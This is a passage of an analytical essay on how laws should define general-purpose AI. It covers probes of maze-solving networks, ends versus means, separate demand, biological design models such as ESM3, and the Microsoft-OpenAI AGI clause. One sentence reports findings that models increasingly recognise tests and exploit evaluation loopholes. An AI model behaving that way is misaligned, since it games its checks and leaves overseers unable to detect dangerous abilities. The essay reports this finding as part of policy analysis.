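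Adding openings generally worked better than removing them. In one of the two networks, adding an opening worked in only 35% of cases and removing one never worked, because that network could not handle texts longer than those it was trained on. The same network represented each opening with two features, one specific to that opening and one shared by all of them. Spies and colleagues think earlier attempts to steer such networks with linear probes failed because pushing along a single probe direction also disturbs the shared feature.

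In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found similar evidence in a network that learned from rewards to steer an agent through mazes to a piece of cheese. One layer partway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid of numbers, and 11 of these channels track the position of the cheese. They replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from a different maze. The network's preferred move at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was somewhere else in that maze, compared with 11% when it was in the same place. Setting one of the layer's 32,768 numbers to a high value often sent the agent towards the matching part of the maze. These channels track the goal rather than the walls, but they too are a by-product of training that the network uses to choose its moves.

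*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives reason for caution in interpreting probes. In the study, GPT-OSS-20B, a language model from OpenAI, moved through mazes drawn in text characters. On 11 × 11 grids, a linear probe identified only 39.1% of the squares correctly, and a small neural network probe identified 75.7%. The probes found the approximate positions of the goal and the agent but did worse on walls. Altering a single layer's activity at the text positions the probes had read did not change the model's moves. Only changes to all layers at once had an effect, and only at certain other positions.

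Yet the model navigated well. On 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of its moves were optimal, compared with 78.7% on 15 × 15 grids. Presumably it can use the grid in the prompt as needed, so it does not have to store an exact map at the points that Arghal and colleagues probed.

### The blind agent under the definition of Gutierrez and colleagues

Under this definition, a general-purpose system can do several distinct tasks, if necessary after adaptation, including at least one that its developers did not specifically train it for. The blind agent is a good test case because it only produces one of four actions, and hardly anyone would call it general-purpose.

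The agent can clearly accomplish one task, reaching a given point. Suppose for now that it also accomplishes anything a probe can read from its memory. Then detecting collisions is a second task, drawing a floor plan is a third, and reporting where it was earlier is a fourth. Wijmans and colleagues could decode its position 100 steps back with an average error of 1.0 metre, compared with 3.2 metres when they gave the decoder a memory from the wrong journey. Four tasks might well count as a range. They are also distinct under the test Crouch and colleagues proposed, because no trivial change of form turns a floor plan into a yes-or-no answer about a collision.

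The remaining clause, on untrained tasks, should exclude the agent. It does exclude bundles of narrow systems such as the voice assistant, and it works as intended for GPT-OSS-20B. OpenAI presumably did not build that model to navigate text mazes, but it can do so once a user describes the maze.

But sub-skills are untrained almost by definition. The blind agent was not specifically rewarded for detecting collisions, drawing plans or remembering positions, so all three satisfy the clause. If the engineers had deliberately trained it on labelled collisions, collision detection would be a task they had specifically trained it for, and would no longer help it meet the clause. An agent whose wall detector arose by accident therefore has a better claim to be general-purpose than an otherwise identical agent whose engineers trained one on purpose. This seems backwards, since the two agents can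 do the same things.

A regulator could make a similar mistake with emergence, which Uuk and colleagues call "generally a good indication of a general purpose system". They mean abilities that appear when developers make a model larger or train it for longer, and most of their examples come from large language models. The blind agent's collision units are emergent only in the looser sense that nobody set out to produce them, and that kind of emergence is common in narrow systems too.

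The words "or be adapted to" make the problem worse. Even if the agent can't detect collisions as it stands, it can do so with the addition of the probe, which has only 3,072 weights and a constant, or ten weights and a constant if 96% accuracy is good enough. Adding the probe leaves the agent's own weights unchanged, whereas fine-tuning, which also counts as adaptation, can change every weight in a network.

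Uuk and colleagues say that narrow systems cannot be adapted the way users adapted GPT-3 in *AI Dungeon*, a fantasy role-playing game built on the model, where players found prompts that gave them access to GPT-3's other abilities. The blind agent cannot be adapted through prompts because it does not accept any, but it can be adapted with readouts.

Gutierrez and colleagues use GPT-3 fine-tuned for translation to illustrate what makes a system general, even though developers fine-tuned it on examples of translation. If translation still counts as a task GPT-3 was not specifically trained for, the clause in the definition must refer to the training that came before the adaptation. The agent would then meet the clause too, because nobody had trained it to report collisions before the readout. A defender of the definition therefore could not exclude the agent on the grounds that researchers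 trained the readout on labelled collisions.

### Encoded, used and available

The argument so far depends on the assumption that a system accomplishes whatever a probe can read from it. A good objection is that a photograph may contain all the information needed to tell that there is a cat in it, but it cannot recognise cats. Similarly, one could argue that the blind agent's memory contains evidence of collisions, but it is the probe that detects them.

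The objection conflates three properties that a skill inside a network can have. The skill's information is encoded if an outsider can recover it from the network's activity, used if changing it changes what the network does, and available if a user can get it as an output without examining the network's internals.

| System and information | Encoded | Used | Available to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
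| Blind agents: collisions | Yes | Probably, as the agents follow walls they cannot see | No, the output is an action |
| Maze transformers of Spies and colleagues: openings | Yes | Yes, though interventions often fail | No, the output is a path |
| GPT-OSS-20B: walls | Poorly, at the points probed | Not shown at those points | Probably, as a user can ask about them |

Encoding the walls is too weak a standard for "can accomplish", because any network that receives a picture of a maze encodes them in its first layer, and so does the image file. Using that information is a better standard, because it shows that wall detection is a real part of how the system works. But a task needs an output, and a signal passed between layers is not an output. GPT-OSS-20B could probably answer a question about the walls even though the probes found only a poor record of them, so a system may also be able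 to do a task without encoding the relevant information well.

Availability is therefore the most sensible reading, and under it the unmodified blind agent accomplishes one task. Its owner could still find the collisions by searching the movement log for forward steps that did not change the agent's position, but then the owner would be detecting them and would not need the network.

This closes the loophole in "can accomplish" but not the one in "be adapted to accomplish", because adding a readout is an adaptation that turns encoded information into an available output. Gutierrez and colleagues could rule out readouts by limiting how much an adaptation may add, but they would then have to explain why ten extra weights are too many when fine-tuning may alter millions. Campos and Laurent avoid this problem because their wording doesn't mention adaptation.

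A smaller gap remains even then, because a company can sell a system with the readout already in place. The untrained-task clause would usually close this gap, since the company would have trained the readout for its job and that training would now be part of the system's own. But not every readout needs training. Mini and colleagues found their eleven channels by looking at them, because the high values in each grid mark the position of the cheese. A company could show one of these grids on a screen next to the route, perhaps to help engineers check the program. The maze solver would then produce a distinct second output that any user could see and that nobody had trained it to produce. A regulator could refuse to count it as a second task only by asking whether anyone wants the picture for its own sake.

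## What it means for a task to be valuable as an end in itself

Wall detection is valuable to a maze solver in the ordinary sense, because the program would do worse without it. Campos and Laurent's definition therefore excludes such sub-skills only if "valuable" means valuable as an end, not merely useful for something else. Taken literally, though, the distinction between ends and means is far too strict for a law about software.

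### Ends and means

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle sorts the things people choose by their reasons for choosing them. People choose wealth, flutes and tools in general for the sake of something else. They choose honour and pleasure for their own sake, but also because they expect these to make them happy. Happiness is the only thing they choose solely for its own sake. Aristotle thought the chain of reasons had to end in something chosen this way, since if it went on for ever, desire would be "empty and vain".

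The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002, updated 2025) illustrates the chain with an imaginary conversation. Someone asked why it is good to help people in need answers that it is good that their needs are satisfied. Asked why that is good, they might say that it brings those people pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is "it just is". The thing they are then calling good has value that does not derive from the value of anything else, and the earlier things in the chain derive their value from it.

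Philosophers have often called this underived value "intrinsic". Korsgaard (2012), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, a paper from 1983, argues that the word conflates two distinctions. The first is between ends and means, or "final and instrumental goods" (quoted in Langton 2007). The second is between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some relation to the rest of the world. A thing can be an end without having its value in itself. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat, whose owner would not swap it for a plastic parka even if the parka were warmer. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Someone might treasure that pen for its own sake, but only because of its history, and a physically identical pen without that history would be worth no more than any other.

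Only the distinction between ends and means matters for defining general-purpose AI. The value of a translation depends on outside facts, such as whether anyone can read the language, but nobody would want to exclude translation for that reason. Wall detection is different because the maze solver's user wants it, if at all, only as a means to solving the maze.

### Why the literal reading fails

If a task counted as valuable only when somebody wanted its result for its own sake, many useful tasks would not count. A tenant wants the landlord's letter translated to find out what the landlord is demanding, and wants to know that in order to keep the flat. People want a spreadsheet of household costs to decide what they can afford. Writing computer code, giving tax advice and reading number plates would be excluded for the same reason.

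No program has a valuable task by Aristotle's strictest standard, because only happiness qualifies and software does not output happiness. His middle category, things people want both for themselves and for something else, would admit a little more, since some people want a poem, a joke or a game of chess partly for its own sake. On this reading, a toy that plays chess, tells jokes and sings lullabies has three valuable tasks, while an office system that translates, drafts contracts, writes code and keeps accounts has none. A law based on this reading would exempt most of the systems that legislators are worried about.

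Korsgaard's work suggests a partial solution. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes her remark about "luxurious instruments", such as an enamelled frying pan, which people value for their own sakes provided that they are useful. If that is coherent, a thing can be an end because it is a good means. A mathematician might value an elegant proof in this way, and perhaps some accountants value a spreadsheet similarly. But a legal category can hardly depend on how people feel about the things they find useful.

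The literal reading would also commit courts to one side of an unresolved debate. John Dewey, the American pragmatist, held that an end in one context is a means in another, so any timeless list of ends is a mistake. Monroe Beardsley went further and argued that nothing has value for its own sake. The encyclopedia article's criticism that Beardsley overreached is probably right, but if he was correct, no system could ever be general-purpose under this reading.

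### Results that someone wants as finished products

Aristotle also uses "end" in a more modest sense that suits software much better. Every craft has its own end. The end of shipbuilding is a ship, and the end of architecture is a house. People want houses for shelter, but the house is still the end of architecture because everything the architect does is for the sake of it. One craft's end can also be another's equipment. A bridle is the end of bridle-making, but riders use it as equipment, and riding in turn serves military strategy.

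In a workable definition for AI, a task is valuable if someone wants its result from the system as a finished product, and not only as a step in the system's other work. The task counts however that person uses the result afterwards.

The philosopher G. E. Moore proposed finding out what is good in itself by imagining things existing "in absolute isolation". A milder version of this test is enough for software. We can imagine that the system stops its other work while the rest of the world stays the same, and ask whether anyone would still want the result of this task. For example, a translation program might also check spelling and produce diagrams of English grammar. People would still want its translations if the spell checker broke, but they would have no use for its grammar diagrams if it stopped translating.

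The test also covers the maze solver that displays one of its internal grids on a screen, with the position of the cheese lit up. Engineers look at this picture only to check how the program chooses its route, so showing it does not count as a task valuable in itself, even though anyone can see it. It would count if a customer wanted to know where the cheese was and did not care about the route.

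The words "from the system" mean that the quality of the system's results matters, because demand for a kind of result does not make every bad attempt at it valuable. Many people want floor plans, but the ones that researchers decoded from the blind agents' memories were so inaccurate that it is hard to imagine anyone wanting them.

"Someone" is deliberately vague, because whose wishes should count is a separate problem. Even if that were settled, a regulator could not run thought experiments on every product and would need evidence instead. There are three sources of evidence, and all of them can mislead.

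### Separate demand

The most direct evidence that a task is valuable as an end in itself is that people pay or ask for its result alone. This is often easy to establish. For example, *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) lists the grammar checker Grammarly and Jigsaw's toxicity detectors as narrow AI. Each is built around one kind of result, so there is little doubt about what its users want from it.

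A chatbot subscriber pays one price for everything, so requests are better evidence than payments of which tasks people value. Someone who types "translate this letter" is asking for a translation, not for the subject of each sentence, although the model may need to find those subjects to translate the letter. Requests also cover results that people want but rarely buy. Morris and colleagues point out that artistic creativity and emotional intelligence may have no well-defined economic value.

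El-Mhamdi and colleagues include Aladdin, the investment firm BlackRock's trading software, among the systems that would rank above a language model if revenue measured generality. Asking only whether there is any separate demand avoids this problem, because the amount of money then doesn't matter.

The day before its release, a model has had no customers or requests, so a test of actual demand would find that it has no valuable tasks. Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) should depend on what a system could do, not on whether it is deployed, since legal or ethical obstacles may keep a capable system off the market. By the same reasoning, the regulator would have to ask what people would request, which is easy to predict for translation and much harder for a result nobody has seen before.

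Looking at the wider market to fill the gap can also mislead. Suppose a software company sells a program that parses sentences, and linguists buy it. Their purchases prove that some people want parsing, but not that anyone wants it from a translation program, whose users never see the parse.

### What outside users can ask for

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose counting the tasks that external users can ask a system to perform, which fits the workable reading well. In support, they draw a comparison with a large firm that delivers one specific service but must also do its own accounting, sales and personnel management. They call the firm specialised as long as it offers few services to outsiders. A bakery chain with forty bookkeepers, for example, becomes an accountancy firm as well only when it starts to do other companies' books.

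Internal complexity does not make a system general. A network might have trillions of parameters and thousands of sub-skills and still only recommend videos to its users. A system's interface is also easier to inspect than people's wishes, because it is usually documented.

But an interface can include things nobody wants for their own sake. Programs commonly report their version number, the time they took, an error code and perhaps a confidence score. A user can request all of these but would have no interest in them if the program stopped doing its main work. The provider also designs the interface, so it can influence the count.

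A third difficulty is that users may get a system to do more than its interface was meant to offer, as players of *AI Dungeon* did with GPT-3. A regulator should therefore start with the manual but count what users can actually get the system to do.

External users should include anyone outside the software, even employees of the company that built it. Otherwise, a powerful model that a company lets only its own staff use would score zero, because it has no external users in the commercial sense. An employee who asks the model for a market forecast is a user, and the forecast is a finished product even if no one outside the company sees it.

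### Work that people already do for pay

If employers pay people to produce a result, somebody evidently wants it. This suggests testing AI on paid jobs, an idea that Nils Nilsson, an early leader of AI research, proposed in 2005. His "employment test" would replace the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. AI programs would pass if they could do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Foresight Institute's *robo habilis* quotes his suggestion to measure progress by the fraction of jobs machines can do.

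Nilsson was defining human-level AI, which is a far higher bar than general-purpose AI. In *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012) discussed his related claim that human-level AI would imply the automation of most tasks people perform for pay. They treated such automation as a pragmatic goal because they thought general intelligence varied too much in humans to be measured in fine detail. A test for general-purpose AI can drop the high bar and still use paid work as evidence of value.

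The test has an advantage over separate demand because it can be applied before a system has customers. *What is AGI?* (2013), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests drawing up a standard list of economically important jobs and giving machines a vocational exam for each, such as the written and driving tests for an American commercial driver's licence. A regulator could give similar exams to a model still in the laboratory.

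Nilsson's lecture slides *Human-Level Artificial Intelligence & Cognitive Science* (2008) include a sample of such jobs from a list of more than 1,500, among them proofreader, paralegal, security guard and geographer. The slides also separate activities that AI researchers have tried to program, such as playing games and recognising speech, from processes thought to be involved in intelligence, such as search, edge extraction and syntactic analysis. The second group looks like a list of sub-skills. Finding walls in a picture is close to edge extraction, and parsing is syntactic analysis. Nilsson made this distinction to describe approaches to AI research, but it is close to the one needed to separate valuable tasks from sub-skills.

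Nilsson's list of activities doesn't quite match the set of tasks that are valuable as ends in themselves. Speech recognition is on the list, for example, but in a voice assistant it may be only a step towards switching on a lamp.

Jobs are also bundles of tasks, and lists that break them up again include tasks that are useful only as a means to something else. According to Uuk and colleagues, the O*NET database contains about 19,500 task statements. For an electrical engineer, these can include operating design software, though the client only wants the design. A list of what people do at work will record such sub-skills along with the results. Lists made for testing AI have the same problem. BIG-bench, a collection of 213 tasks for language models, includes identifying the legal moves in a chess position, which hardly anyone except a tournament arbiter wants to know for its own sake.

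Past and present jobs are an unreliable guide in other ways too. People clearly want all the pages on the web ranked in a fraction of a second, though no clerk ever did this. Old jobs also disappear. MIRI reports that Nilsson changed his test from performing jobs to being able to automate them, partly because many of today's jobs will probably disappear, as making buggy whips did.

Morris and colleagues want benchmarks to use real-world tasks that people value, and they include social and artistic value along with economic value. That is a sensible correction, since a good deal of valuable work, such as comforting a friend, is unpaid. But "tasks that people value" cannot replace the finished-product condition, because people also value abilities that are only a means to an end. For example, they value a robot vacuum cleaner's ability to detect walls, and wouldn't buy one without it, but only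 because it helps the robot clean the floor.

In practice the first two tests work best together, because the interface shows whether users can get a result and demand shows whether they want it. Paid human work is mainly useful as a substitute for evidence of demand when a system is too new to have any.

### The same skill in different products

The table applies the tests to four skills, three of them in more than one product. The last column follows the workable reading.

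| Skill and setting | Does anyone want it alone from this system? | Can a user get it? | Do people do it for pay? | Valuable task here? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wall detection in a maze solver | No | No | Yes, surveyors | No |
| Wall detection in software that draws floor plans | Yes, estate agents | Yes | Yes, surveyors | Yes |
| Wall detection in a module sold to makers of robot vacuums | Yes, the makers | Yes | Yes, surveyors | Yes |
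| Wall detection in the finished vacuum | No, unless owners want a map | Only if an app shows the map | Yes, surveyors | Usually not |
| Grammar parsing in a translator | No | No | Rarely, some linguists | No |
| Speech recognition in an assistant that only obeys commands | No | No | Yes, typists | No |
| Speech recognition in an assistant that also takes dictation | Yes | Yes | Yes, typists | Yes |
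| Position evaluation in a chess program that only plays | No | No | Yes, coaches | No |
| Position evaluation in a program for analysing games | Yes | Yes | Yes, coaches | Yes |

Rows about the same skill have the same entry in the paid-work column but different verdicts. Surveyors are paid to map walls whether or not a maze solver also detects them, so the paid-work test cannot distinguish one setting from another. The other two tests can, because they concern a particular product and its users.

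Two companies can correctly give different answers about whether the same code performs a task that is valuable as an end in itself. Wall detection is the supplier's whole product, but the company that builds it into a robot vacuum uses it as a step towards a clean floor, which is all the owner wants. Wall detection serves cleaning as bridle-making serves riding in Aristotle's example.

For the voice assistant, whether speech recognition is valuable as an end in itself can change from one request to the next. Someone who says "set a timer for ten minutes" wants the timer and will never see a transcript, but someone who says "tell Ana I'm running late" wants the words themselves, because the transcript is the message. One kind of request is enough for the task to count, so speech recognition becomes one of the assistant's valuable tasks once it takes dictation. Morris and colleagues still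 classify assistants such as Siri and Alexa as narrow, a category that covers a "clearly scoped" set of tasks as well as a single task.

A typical chess engine looks several moves ahead, scores each position it could reach, and chooses the move that leads to the best score it can force. Someone who just wants an opponent needs only the move. But a player reviewing a lost game may want to see that the score dropped from +0.3 to −2.1 on move 24 (the unit is roughly the value of a pawn), and may not care which move the engine would have played. For that player, the score is the result they want. Nobody asks for the scores of the millions of other positions the engine looked at along the way. "Position evaluation" therefore covers both a result that people want and an intermediate step they never see.

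A chess engine used for analysis, such as Stockfish, has at least two valuable tasks, choosing moves and judging positions, yet Morris and colleagues reasonably list Stockfish as narrow. Requiring tasks to be valuable excludes sub-skills that are used only inside a product, but some narrow systems still have more than one valuable task. The range requirement has to exclude those systems.

### Value belongs to a skill in a setting

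Two companies could use identical copies of a network that finds walls in pictures, one in a maze game and the other to make floor plans for sale. A linear probe would give the same readings on both copies, but wall detection would be a valuable task only for the second product. Whether the network encodes the walls and uses that information depends on the network alone, while the value of the result also depends on what the product gives its users and what they want from it.

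This is no more mysterious than the difference in worth between Lincoln's pen and a physically identical one from the same box. But it means that nobody can count a system's valuable tasks from its weights alone, and that an official list of valuable skills will give some wrong answers however carefully experts compile it. Speech recognition, for example, should count for an assistant that takes dictation but not for one that only obeys spoken commands, so the list will be wrong about one of them whether or not it includes that skill.

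A defender of the definition can reply that the law only has to specify the setting. For instance, it could count a task if users of the system, as the provider supplies it, want the result as a finished product. Every row of the table then has one answer. Product-safety law already specifies the setting for geotextiles used in roads and dams. This is a good reply because a property that depends on the setting is not vague once the setting is known.

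Fixing the setting, though, gives the provider back some control over classification, because the provider decides how to supply the system. Avoiding that control was a large part of the reason for having a separate category. A company could get rid of a valuable task by removing a transcript from the screen. This is fair enough if users can no longer get the transcript, since they have lost something. It is more troubling if they can still get it with a cleverly worded request, so everything a user can obtain without altering the system has to count.

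A network that a developer supplies to other companies is harder to classify. Its direct users are programmers, who may ask it for anything its interface allows, while their customers see only a travel guide or a homework helper. A regulator could classify the network once, based on what the programmers can get from it, or classify each finished product separately. The second approach might give the same network dozens of classifications, all of which the regulator would have to track.

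Settings also change after a product is on the market. If a vacuum maker releases an update that lets owners see and save a map of their home, the vacuum may gain a valuable task even though its wall detector hasn't changed. The same could happen without an update if customers found a use for an output they had previously ignored.

The law could avoid much of this by choosing a broader setting, such as any use that a provider can reasonably foresee, so that packaging matters less. But drawing floor plans is a foreseeable use of a wall detector, and teaching grammar is a foreseeable use of a parser, so nearly all the sub-skills that "valuable" was supposed to exclude would count again.

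The narrower rule is probably better on balance. It will sometimes put two copies of one network into different legal categories, which looks odd and gives companies near the boundary a reason to rearrange their products. The rule makes little difference for a large language model wherever users can type what they like, because they can ask for translations, recipes and computer code, and they evidently want all of them.

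## Whose valuation counts, and what happens to harmful skills

A language model that can write recipes and computer code can usually write a fraudulent email as well. Few people want that skill in a product, which leads to the main objection to the word "valuable". Laws on AI exist largely to prevent harm, so a definition that counts only what people value may pass over the skills regulators should worry about most. In steps, the argument is:

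1. The point of regulating general-purpose AI is to prevent harm.
2. Under Campos and Laurent's definition, only valuable tasks help to make a system general-purpose.
3. Some dangerous skills are valuable to nobody, or only to criminals.
4. Therefore the definition disregards some of the skills that regulation ought to address.

The premises are mostly true. Only criminals want the skill of writing fraudulent emails, and hardly anybody wants a model that behaves differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) finds that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release.

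But the conclusion is about skills, whereas legal duties apply to whole systems. A chatbot that can do fifty valuable tasks is general-purpose, and a regulator can then examine everything it does, including the things nobody wants. To show that the definition fails, a critic must also show that some dangerous system has too few valuable tasks to qualify. A program that only guesses passwords is such a system, but it has a single task whether or not anybody values it, so any definition based on generality would exclude it.

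The word "valuable" changes the test's result only if a system has several distinct skills but too few valuable ones. Apart from systems with many sub-skills, the most likely case is a criminal toolkit that writes malware, drafts fraudulent emails and imitates voices. Whether it is general-purpose depends on whether criminals' wishes count in deciding what is valuable.

### Counting what attackers want

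Harmful skills should count. A task is valuable in the relevant sense if someone wants its result as a finished product, and a gang that pays for malware does. If harmful skills didn't count, the maker of a malware toolkit could argue that it performs no valuable tasks because all its customers are criminals. If legislators worried that judges would take "valuable" to imply approval, they could write "results that some person wants, lawfully or not".

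One drawback is that attackers sometimes want things that ordinary users treat as by-products. A spam filter scores each message and hides those above a limit. The owner of the inbox only wants the spam gone, but a spammer would like to see the score and reword a message until it gets through. If the filter reveals its scores, scoring messages counts as a second valuable task because the spammer values it. That seems tolerable, because two tasks are too few to count as a range.

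A bigger difficulty is getting evidence of what criminals want. Market surveys don't cover them, so a regulator would often have to guess. Security analyses can help. Those that Bengio and colleagues summarise indicate that malicious actors and state-associated groups already use AI in cyberattacks.

Even this generous reading does not cover the ability to recognise a test. A different reply does cover it, namely that the definition might settle only which systems are in scope and leave danger to a second test. Bengio and colleagues do this themselves when they define general-purpose AI by the variety of its tasks and then choose separately which risks to study. Similarly, a law can define a lorry by its weight, without mentioning brakes, and then require a brake test.

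But the reply fails if the brake test applies only to lorries and some light vehicles are just as dangerous. In the EU, specialised models for designing proteins and other biological molecules are roughly in the position of those light vehicles.

### Biological design models

ESM3, from the company EvolutionaryScale, is roughly a language model for proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, its three-dimensional structure or keywords for its function, and the model fills in what is missing. Researchers can use such models to develop vaccines and treatments. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* that ESM3 could also make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They concede that their ratings are subjective, and some researchers they cite think today's biological tools are unlikely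 to add much to the real-world risk.

EU law applies its stricter duties for systemic risk only to models that already count as general-purpose. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, the two main signs that a model is general-purpose are more than 10²³ arithmetic operations in training and the ability to generate language, or images or video from text. ESM3 generates proteins instead, and Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe’s AI Law*, suggests two ways to count it as general-purpose. The Commission could declare that protein sequences are a language, or use the guidelines' exception for other models that perform a wide range of distinct tasks.

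Qureshi and colleagues take "language" in the guidelines to mean human language. This is surely right, since the stated reason for the criterion is that language lets models communicate, store knowledge and reason. They conclude that the Act does not meaningfully regulate ESM3 at present. Yet an annex to the Act lists biological sequences among the factors to consider when judging systemic risk.

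Even if the Commission accepted proteins as a language, the free version of ESM3, which people can download and run themselves, would probably still fail the computing criterion. Qureshi and colleagues say that developers used 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train it, but they also say it has 1.4 billion parameters and was trained on 771 billion tokens. At the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that is about 6.5 × 10²¹ operations. Hopkins gives 10²⁴ as the figure for the largest version, which is more plausible.

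The word "valuable" did not cause any of this, since the EU guidelines do not use it as a criterion. ESM3 has several valuable tasks, because researchers want its predicted structures, new sequences and descriptions of function as finished products. These tasks are also distinct by the test of Crouch and colleagues, because no trivial change of form turns a sequence into a structure. The only part of Campos and Laurent's wording that might exclude ESM3 is the clause about untrained tasks, since ESM3's developers trained it to fill in these kinds of information. On value alone, Campos and Laurent's wording handles ESM3 better than the EU's language criterion does.

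Still, a tool that only predicts a virus's virulence performs one valuable task. Hopkins points out that it could take its input from another narrow model that generates viral genomes. Neither is general-purpose, and the danger may come from combining them.

These tools could have rules of their own. Qureshi and colleagues list four remedies for ESM3 and similar models:

- designating ESM3 under the existing Act by reading "generality" broadly
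- revising the guidelines, for instance to recognise generality within a specialised domain
- amending the Act so that a model can pose systemic risk without being general-purpose
- using other laws, such as export controls

They prefer the first two because an amendment would take a long time, but the amendment is the cleaner solution. The next dangerous tool may have only one use, and if "general-purpose" covers whatever is dangerous, the term no longer indicates how many uses a system has.

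*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025) describes a similar option for the UK, which is to identify the riskiest biological design tools, require an assessment of each, and perhaps allow only researchers with relevant expertise unrestricted access. Restricting access would come too late for models people have already downloaded. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites an analysis that found 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools and assessed 57 of the most advanced in detail. Of those it classed as potentially dangerous, 61.5% were fully open-source.

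Other rules focus on the laboratory. The European Commission's *European Biotech Act* (2025), proposed that December, responds partly to uneven national rules on screening products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens. According to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, the proposal would introduce screening and reporting duties for certain high-risk products and for benchtop machines that make DNA, and an advisory group would monitor risks from AI models in biology. The Council was still discussing the proposal in September 2026, according to documents listed by the Austrian Parliament.

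*AI enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* (2026), a hackathon paper, reports a similar pattern in Britain and America. It maps 18 policy instruments against protein-design tools and finds that the instruments are fragmented and mostly apply after a model has produced its output. Checks on DNA orders work whichever model someone used, but they put no duty on the model's developer.

### Money as a measure of value

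On the finished-product reading, one person's demand is enough to make a task valuable. A legislator who wanted to ignore trivial demand would need to set a threshold and choose a unit to measure demand in. Money is the obvious choice, and OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly tried it.

Microsoft and OpenAI's 2019 contract became public in 2026 as a trial exhibit. According to *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026), the contract counted a system as AGI if it was highly autonomous and outperformed people at most economically valuable work. Microsoft stood to lose its rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI built such a system. Reuters' *OpenAI's AGI chase is a tricky mix of concept and contract* notes that the definition would be hard to apply, because the economic value of many jobs is difficult to define and it is unclear whether anyone could measure a system's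 performance without deploying it.

A later agreement added a profit threshold. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, quotes a press report that AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The Decoder's *The true definition of AGI is maximum returns* describes this as a condition on top of outperforming humans.

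El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that by such a standard BlackRock's Aladdin would be more general than a language model. This example is weaker than it looks, because they describe the standard as revenue rather than profit, and their figure for Aladdin, $21.6 trillion in 2020, is the value of the assets it managed, not what anyone earned from it. Aladdin would also fail the other condition, because it doesn't outperform humans at most work. Their second example, Google's advertising business, is better. It took in about $238 billion in 2023, so it could presumably earn $100 billion in profit within a few years while doing little except place advertisements. The objection succeeds as an argument against using money alone to measure generality.

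The agreement no longer contains any such test. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI. The companies amended the deal again on 27 April 2026. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", according to OpenAI (2026). *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (Irish Times, 2026) reports that the AGI clause is gone, and quotes a person familiar with Microsoft's position who was glad not to have to fear that OpenAI would trigger it.

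Reuters compares the clause to early catastrophe bonds, which pay out after disasters such as hurricanes. Their vague terms led to years of litigation, so issuers moved to triggers that anyone can check, such as the wind speed at a named place. A profit target is also an easily checked trigger, but it can be a poor measure of what people care about.

### Users and social worth

Counting users has a similar fault. A spam filter with one task may have a billion users, while a model that does fifty jobs for a small research institute may have a few dozen. Thresholds based on money or user numbers would also tend to miss the biological tools, since the smallest ESM3 model is free for academic research and useful mainly to specialists.

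Neither measure captures the social and artistic value that Morris and colleagues wanted to include, but nobody has a unit for it that a court could use.

The test should probably set no threshold for value, since "valuable" only has to exclude sub-skills such as wall detection. Legislators can address how much people want a result in rules about a system's impact.

### Hidden value judgements

Some critics would say that no choice of measure is neutral. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) argues that intelligence is a "thick" concept, one that both describes and evaluates, as "healthy" does. Anyone who defines artificial general intelligence therefore has to decide which behaviour is desirable, often without saying so.

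They find such decisions throughout the literature. OpenAI's phrase "economically valuable work" implies that other work matters less. To pass Mustafa Suleyman and Michael Bhaskar's test, an AI must turn $100,000 into $1 million within several months, which rewards making money. Morris and colleagues set out to provide a common language for comparing models, but left physical tasks out of their framework without explaining why. By contrast, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

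This criticism applies less directly to a legal definition of general-purpose AI, which need not refer to intelligence. A regulator can also determine whether someone wants a translation, as a question of fact, without approving of the translation. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues accept value judgements but want people to make them openly and democratically, and a statute that uses the word "valuable" at least makes it open that a value judgement is involved.

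However, the judgements can return when a regulator gathers evidence. Sales figures reflect only the wishes of people with money. Suppose a model translates into a language with 4,000 speakers, none of whom can afford a subscription. The task is valuable because they want the translations, but a regulator who looked only at sales would miss it. An official list of tasks would also omit it if the people who compiled the list had never heard of the language.

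The AI Now Institute favours a broad category. Its researchers, along with experts from other organisations, helped lead the 2023 policy brief that supported the Council's definition. More than 50 institutions and individuals signed the brief. It argues that general-purpose models carry risks that companies building applications on them cannot effectively mitigate, so the law has to apply to the original developers. It also warns against endorsing narrow evaluation methods, which could turn scrutiny into a box-ticking exercise.

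A broad category would reduce the problem of harmful skills because fewer dangerous systems would fall outside it. ESM3 might well qualify under the Council's wording, which includes pattern detection, but many harmless products might too, perhaps including the house-price formula. AI Now's argument is strong for widely used models whose faults spread to everything built on them, but it gives little reason to regulate a formula that an estate agent can check by hand.

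### Relabelling a valuable skill

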